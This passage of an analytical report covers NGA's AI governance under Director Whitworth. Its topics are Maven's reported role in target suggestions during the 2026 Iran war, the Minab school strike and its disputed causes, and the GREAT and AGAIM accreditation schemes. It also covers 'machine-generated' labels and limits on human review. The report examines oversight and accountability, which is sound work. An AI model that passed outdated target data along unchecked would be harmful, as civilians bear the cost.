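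The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applied to weapon systems, and did not specify how long a person must spend on a target suggested by planning software or what that person must check.

### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, less than four months after Whitworth left NGA. The Pentagon has openly discussed its use of the Maven Smart System in that war. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley told a Palantir conference on 12 March that the system combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike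 a target.

Accounts differ on AI's role in choosing the targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. A thousand suggestions in a day would be about 42 an hour, far below the pace the Army wanted.

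On that first day, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, many of them children, while a UN fact-finding mission later counted 157. The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images reviewed by NPR show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016 (Michigan Public, 2026). The school had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

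The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), a legal analysis for Lawfare, argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case. The US military's preliminary findings are public only through press reports, which said that American forces were probably responsible. Just Security's summary of the findings attributed the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, a different agency from NGA. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that these findings already showed a violation of the laws of war, because the military had to take all feasible precautions even if it did not mean to hit a school.

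The full Pentagon investigation was still unpublished on 23 October. A week earlier, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after 3 November at the earliest. All other information about AI's part in the strike therefore consists of claims by unnamed officials, which changed over time.

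In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike on an Iranian school and that human error was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources. By September, Bloomberg was citing officials involved in the unreleased review who listed "overreliance on artificial intelligence," old imagery and staff cuts among the causes, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg also reported Maven had recommended the site as a target.

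The earlier and later accounts could both be true. If a database listed the building as military, the Maven Smart System could have recommended it even if no computer-vision model misread an image, and reviewers with the same outdated record would have had little reason to object. The reported fault is in the record, so the strike is weak evidence about the accuracy of NGA's models and better evidence about what happens when software passes old information along quickly.

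Two other reports suggest that the military had the information it needed. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, wrote that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the note was missed and that the systems were not connected. Whitworth expected NGA's warning work to produce this sort of observation. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said that these warnings appeared in the target-development platform itself. If so, this part of the failure was the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode the software's warnings.

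Whitworth's safeguards also depended on rules that other people set. He had said that rules of engagement determined how much confidence an attack required. Michigan Public reported that Hegseth complained publicly of "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began. His complaint shows that the high bar Whitworth described was not permanent in American targeting, though it does not show that Hegseth lowered the standard for identification.

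Retired Gen. David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. If he was right, the strike met Whitworth's condition that a person decide. But the public would know whom to hold accountable only if the Pentagon disclosed who approved the target and what that person knew about the school.

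## How did he want NGA to vouch for AI models and automated products?

Whitworth argued that NGA should set the standards for GEOINT AI because the agency made so many of the government's positive identifications. At the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2024, he said it had a responsibility to "set standards and enforce them". He gave staff a coin inscribed "NGA: Vanguard of Distinction".

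This is a good argument for giving NGA a large say in the standards, since few other agencies know as much about how identifications go wrong. It is a weaker argument for having NGA judge whether models meet them, because the agency also builds and uses models and would sometimes be evaluating its own work.

Whitworth wanted NGA to certify the people who work with GEOINT AI, through a scheme called GREAT, and to accredit the models, through one called AGAIM.

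### GREAT, the course for people

GREAT stands for GEOINT Responsible AI Training. Whitworth (2023), in *Remarks as delivered by NGA Director Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth*, told a Pentagon intelligence conference that December that NGA was setting it up. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI six weeks earlier. NGA ran pilot classes in April and May 2024, and in August Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that the course was for "all coders and users of GEOINT AI". (The transcript spells it "GRAIT".)

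Developers and users study different material, suited to the problems each group faces. According to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page on NGA's website, the course teaches both groups to assess the risks of applying AI to GEOINT and covers the law of armed conflict and ways to limit civilian harm. At the end, they sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly.

Whitworth was less clear about who had to take the course. In August he said the plan was to make it available "eventually" across the organisations that produce and use GEOINT. Three months later he told the Council that everyone who touched the code went through it. That could include NGA's programmers but leave out most of the people who rely on the models, such as soldiers who look at detections on a map and never touch the code. He did not say how many people had finished the course.

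The pledge is a limited safeguard. It makes it harder to claim ignorance of the rules, but a person can sign it sincerely and still fail to notice that a model no longer works in fog.

Whitworth told the Council that the training course, GREAT, was based partly on Biden's order and partly on "our own intuition". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Whitworth was still promoting the course that May.

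### AGAIM, the grades for models

Whitworth announced AGAIM, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, on 30 August 2024. He defined it as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models. NGA (2024) used nearly the same words in its press release four days later.

He described four levels to the Council, and a model has to pass each one before it can try for the next:

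1. Evaluators look at the documentation, the certification of the staff and the training regimen.
2. They look at the data used to build the model.
3. They compare the model's outputs with its inputs, which for computer vision means comparing its detections with the images.
4. He did not describe this level, and said NGA would probably not get to it "for a while".

Whitworth said he had based the scheme on the way the US military estimates collateral damage, the harm that a strike may do to civilians. However, the two scales run in opposite directions. Planners estimating collateral damage move to a higher level when a proposed strike fails the check at a lower one, so a high level is a sign of danger, while in AGAIM it is a sign of quality.

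As Whitworth described it, a model could hold level-two accreditation before NGA's evaluators had compared its detections with any images. The developer would presumably have made that comparison, and the evaluators would have read the results. But a commander can conclude little from hearing that a model is "accredited" without also learning its accreditation level.

The grade is also separate from the question of how much autonomy a system should have. "We're not addressing autonomy necessarily, we're addressing just the quality of the model," Whitworth told the reporters. A model would get the same grade whether it marked vehicles for an analyst to check or steered a drone towards them. When a reporter asked whether NGA would do the scoring, Whitworth said that NGA would set the standards and that he would discuss such details with his superiors first.

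When another reporter asked about generative AI, which produces text or images, he said the scheme covered only computer vision. That excluded the language models NGA was about to start testing.

In his May 2025 keynote, Whitworth announced that NGA had accredited its first two models, one used by NGA Maven and the other developed by another intelligence agency. He did not give their levels. He said NGA had also set criteria for its "model card", a standard document that typically describes what a model is for, what data went into it and how well it did in tests. NGA does not appear to have published the criteria.

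Two models in nearly nine months is slow for an agency whose director said the number of models was rising significantly. Whitworth seemed aware of this and promised to make the process "swift and repeatable", unlike what he called the onerous security approvals that government software needs before it can run on official networks.

Elsewhere in the keynote he praised a field kit called GAMBLER, which lets a unit train a model for its own needs in "hours or days, instead of months". He did not say how AGAIM would apply to such models. A brigade that trains a model to find a new type of launcher will want to use it that week. Accreditation also applies to the version of a model that evaluators saw, but Whitworth wanted analysts to refine models constantly, so NGA would have to decide how large a change calls for a new evaluation.

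### Accreditation since he left

Whitworth assigned this work to specific officials before he retired. NGA put its chief AI officer, Mark Munsell, in charge of governing AI through AGAIM and GREAT. In 2025 the agency also created the position of director for AI standards. Executive Gov reported Whitworth as saying that the director's job was to keep AI development in line with American values and rules of engagement.

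NGA continued and expanded the scheme after he left. In spring 2026 it invited companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation process, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) called it the A-GAME campaign and gave its closing date as 21 July, so it probably opened around 22 April. NGA does not seem to have announced how many models passed.

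In 2024 Whitworth said it remained to be seen whether companies would adopt the standard. The 2026 campaign gave them a reason to do so. SpaceNews reported that firms with accredited models could have an advantage in competing for government contracts. That should bring in more models, but a company whose model fails may lose business and will have a strong reason to dispute the result. NGA's answer to the reporter's question about scoring therefore matters more than it did for a pilot with two models.

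Outsiders have said little publicly about AGAIM itself. The closest to a criticism is the inspectors general's finding that NGA had no formal process for managing Maven's AI capabilities. Accreditation does not provide one, because models are accredited one at a time.

### The "machine-generated" label

In June 2025 Whitworth told a Washington conference that NGA was sending out intelligence products that no person had worked on. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that each one had a border reading "machine-generated GEOINT". He suggested NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely. He wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so they could "possibly ask additional questions".

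The label includes a matrix that shows which steps a machine did. Whitworth gave two examples: exploitation, which means extracting intelligence from the image, and dissemination, which means sending out the result. Automating these steps carries very different risks. Software that sends out an analyst's report on a ship saves some clerical work, but if software identified the ship, perhaps nobody at NGA has looked at the picture. Whitworth called the products "100 percent machine-generated", but the matrix would be of little use if that were true of all of them.

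At the same event, Whitworth made his remark about models allowing for a human double-check. He applied it to targeting, warning and navigation, which is almost everything NGA does, but he also praised products that no person had checked.

The two statements are consistent if he meant that a person should check a product before anyone acts on it, rather than before NGA sends it out. The label would then mean that a person still has to check the product. This works for another imagery analyst, who can call up the image and look, but it works badly for a president or a commander, who lacks the training and time and can only ask someone else.

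The label would help more if it also showed how often the machine was wrong. NGA's spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the notes let readers quickly understand the role machines had played, but did not mention error rates or accreditation levels. The agency would not release the template, so it may contain more. As Whitworth and the spokesperson described it, a reader learns that a model identified the ship, but not whether that model had passed level one or level three.

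His successor, Bredenkamp, has taken a similar position. In May 2026, Breaking Defense reported, Bredenkamp said humans would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", wording that does not specify which decisions those are.

### What NGA had automated

Whitworth said in the May 2025 keynote that NGA's Office of Geography had produced 7,500 new maps, covering all of Latin America, in a little over seven and a half weeks. The old process would have taken seven and a half years.

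Going from about 1,000 maps a year to about 1,000 a week is a 52-fold gain in output. But Whitworth also said that a single map used to take about two months and now took 20 minutes. That is more than 4,000 times faster in calendar time, or about 1,000 times faster counting only working hours.

Both claims can be true, because the office must have worked on many maps at once. To finish 1,000 a year at two months each, it would have needed about 167 in progress at any time. With the new tools, it could have finished the set in seven and a half weeks by working on just two maps at a time around the clock. The speed of the tools therefore probably didn't limit the job, and much of the time may have gone into preparing data and checking results. The 52-fold figure is the one that matters to a commander waiting for the whole set.

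His other examples were more modest:

| Task | Before | After | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of 7,500 maps | 7.5 years | About 7.5 weeks | 52-fold |
| Damage-monitoring product for Gaza | About 600 staff hours | About 200 staff hours | Threefold |
| Processing maritime safety messages | Not given | About 65 percent less time | Nearly threefold |
| Preparing data on ports | Not given | 90 percent less time | Tenfold |
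| Writing a request for satellite images | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | Twelvefold |

The maritime system sorts 1,100 messages a day for the office that warns ships of hazards. Whitworth said it had also reduced data-entry errors by 35 percent, but he did not say how many errors remained. He gave no accuracy figures for the other examples. The port system collects text from notices, periodicals and port websites, and combines it with imagery to identify features such as damaged or newly built infrastructure.

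AI does not explain all of these gains. Whitworth credited the faster image requests to a simpler user interface, and the Gaza saving partly to good record-keeping. He used "AI" and "automation" interchangeably when discussing the maps, although software can draw a map from a database by fixed rules, without machine learning.

The maps also depend on foundation data, NGA's basic description of terrain, roads and buildings. In July 2026 NGA asked companies for AI that could detect changes to this data anywhere in the world (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). According to MeriTalk, the agency said that finding and entering these changes was still labour-intensive. So although NGA had been able to draw a map in 20 minutes for more than a year, it had no easy way to tell whether the map was out of date.

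### Plans for language models, mixed data and anomalies

Whitworth wanted to use language models to handle the volume of detections that computer vision produces. In his May 2025 House testimony, he said NGA was running several pilots in which generative models sifted through millions of detections and reports. He said it was also developing "geospatial agents", software that lets a language model look up geographic data and help write intelligence products. In the keynote a week later, he added that NGA was starting to train the best commercial models on its own archive of reports.

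This makes one model depend on another's output. If the computer-vision model misses a launcher, the language model that summarises its detections will receive no information about the launcher, and a fluent summary may make the gap harder to notice.

Multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data together, could help with that problem. An image might show only a truck, while a text report or an electronic signal from the same place suggests that it carries missiles. At the Council in November 2024, Whitworth described such models as "still untapped" and hoped they would help NGA predict events. By May 2025, he said that NGA had at least three tests under way and that they were improving the speed and completeness of positive identification, but he gave no results.

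A normal detector learns from labelled examples, but nobody can label an object that no analyst has seen before. To find anomalies, software has to learn what is usual at a place and flag departures from it, as NGA's analysts do in warning work. According to its website, NGA has assigned much of this job to ASPEN, a five-year modernisation programme that began in May 2023 and is aimed at "searching for unknown behaviors at unknown locations".

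Most unusual things are harmless, such as a wedding or a new car park, so an anomaly detector can easily give analysts too many false alarms. It is also hard to accredit, because level three of AGAIM compares outputs with inputs. An evaluator can check an aircraft detector by counting the aircraft in an image, but has no agreed count of unusual things to check an anomaly detector against.

By mid-2026 NGA had made progress on all three, mostly by turning to industry. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May that the agency had "neither the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced AI models from scratch. Two days earlier, according to SpaceNews, the Pentagon had announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to put their AI on classified networks. Those agreements could give NGA a source of language models. NGA does not seem to have said publicly whether its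 2025 pilots became everyday tools.

SpaceNews described multimodal models as a key area of development and said NGA wanted to combine data that included radar and infrared images. Radar works through cloud and darkness, so a system that includes it can keep observing when ordinary images are unusable. NGA (2026) planned to discuss advanced AI with companies on 10 July, including a follow-on contract for tools that exploit "non-literal" imagery, which doesn't look like an ordinary photograph.

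SpaceNews reported that analysts increasingly relied on AI agents to flag unusual activity. NGA had also bought a simpler version of this. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that the satellite company Vantor had won a $5.3 million contract to detect changes to buildings, roads, vegetation and the ground. Such software can detect a change, but an analyst still has to decide whether it matters.

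### What analysts would do

Whitworth expected analysts to become teachers of AI models. He told the Defense Writers Group that humans were training "that entry level analyst known as a model", and in June 2025 he called them "coaches and mentors". He mentioned signing letters of appreciation for people who had served more than 40 years and asked who could be better than them at refining the models. He said he was not worried about AI replacing people's jobs.

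His comparison raises a problem he did not address. If models do the work of entry-level analysts, NGA may hire fewer beginners, and 40-year veterans have to start as beginners. At the May 2026 GEOINT Symposium, John Wilson of the University of Southern California asked a panel how people would reach senior posts if AI increased the number of those posts but reduced the number of junior ones. SpaceWatch.Global called it the most uncomfortable question of the day. The panellists answered that basic education would matter more, which is probably true, but education does not replace years of looking at images.

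NGA has since concentrated on giving everyone AI skills. Bredenkamp told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was hiring and retraining people for "AI-enabled GEOINT production". By June it was making AI and data management skills an expectation for staff across the workforce (Novelly, 2026, *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline*). This prepares new analysts to work with models. Whether they also learn to recognise a hidden launcher without a model depends on how much unaided work NGA still gives them.
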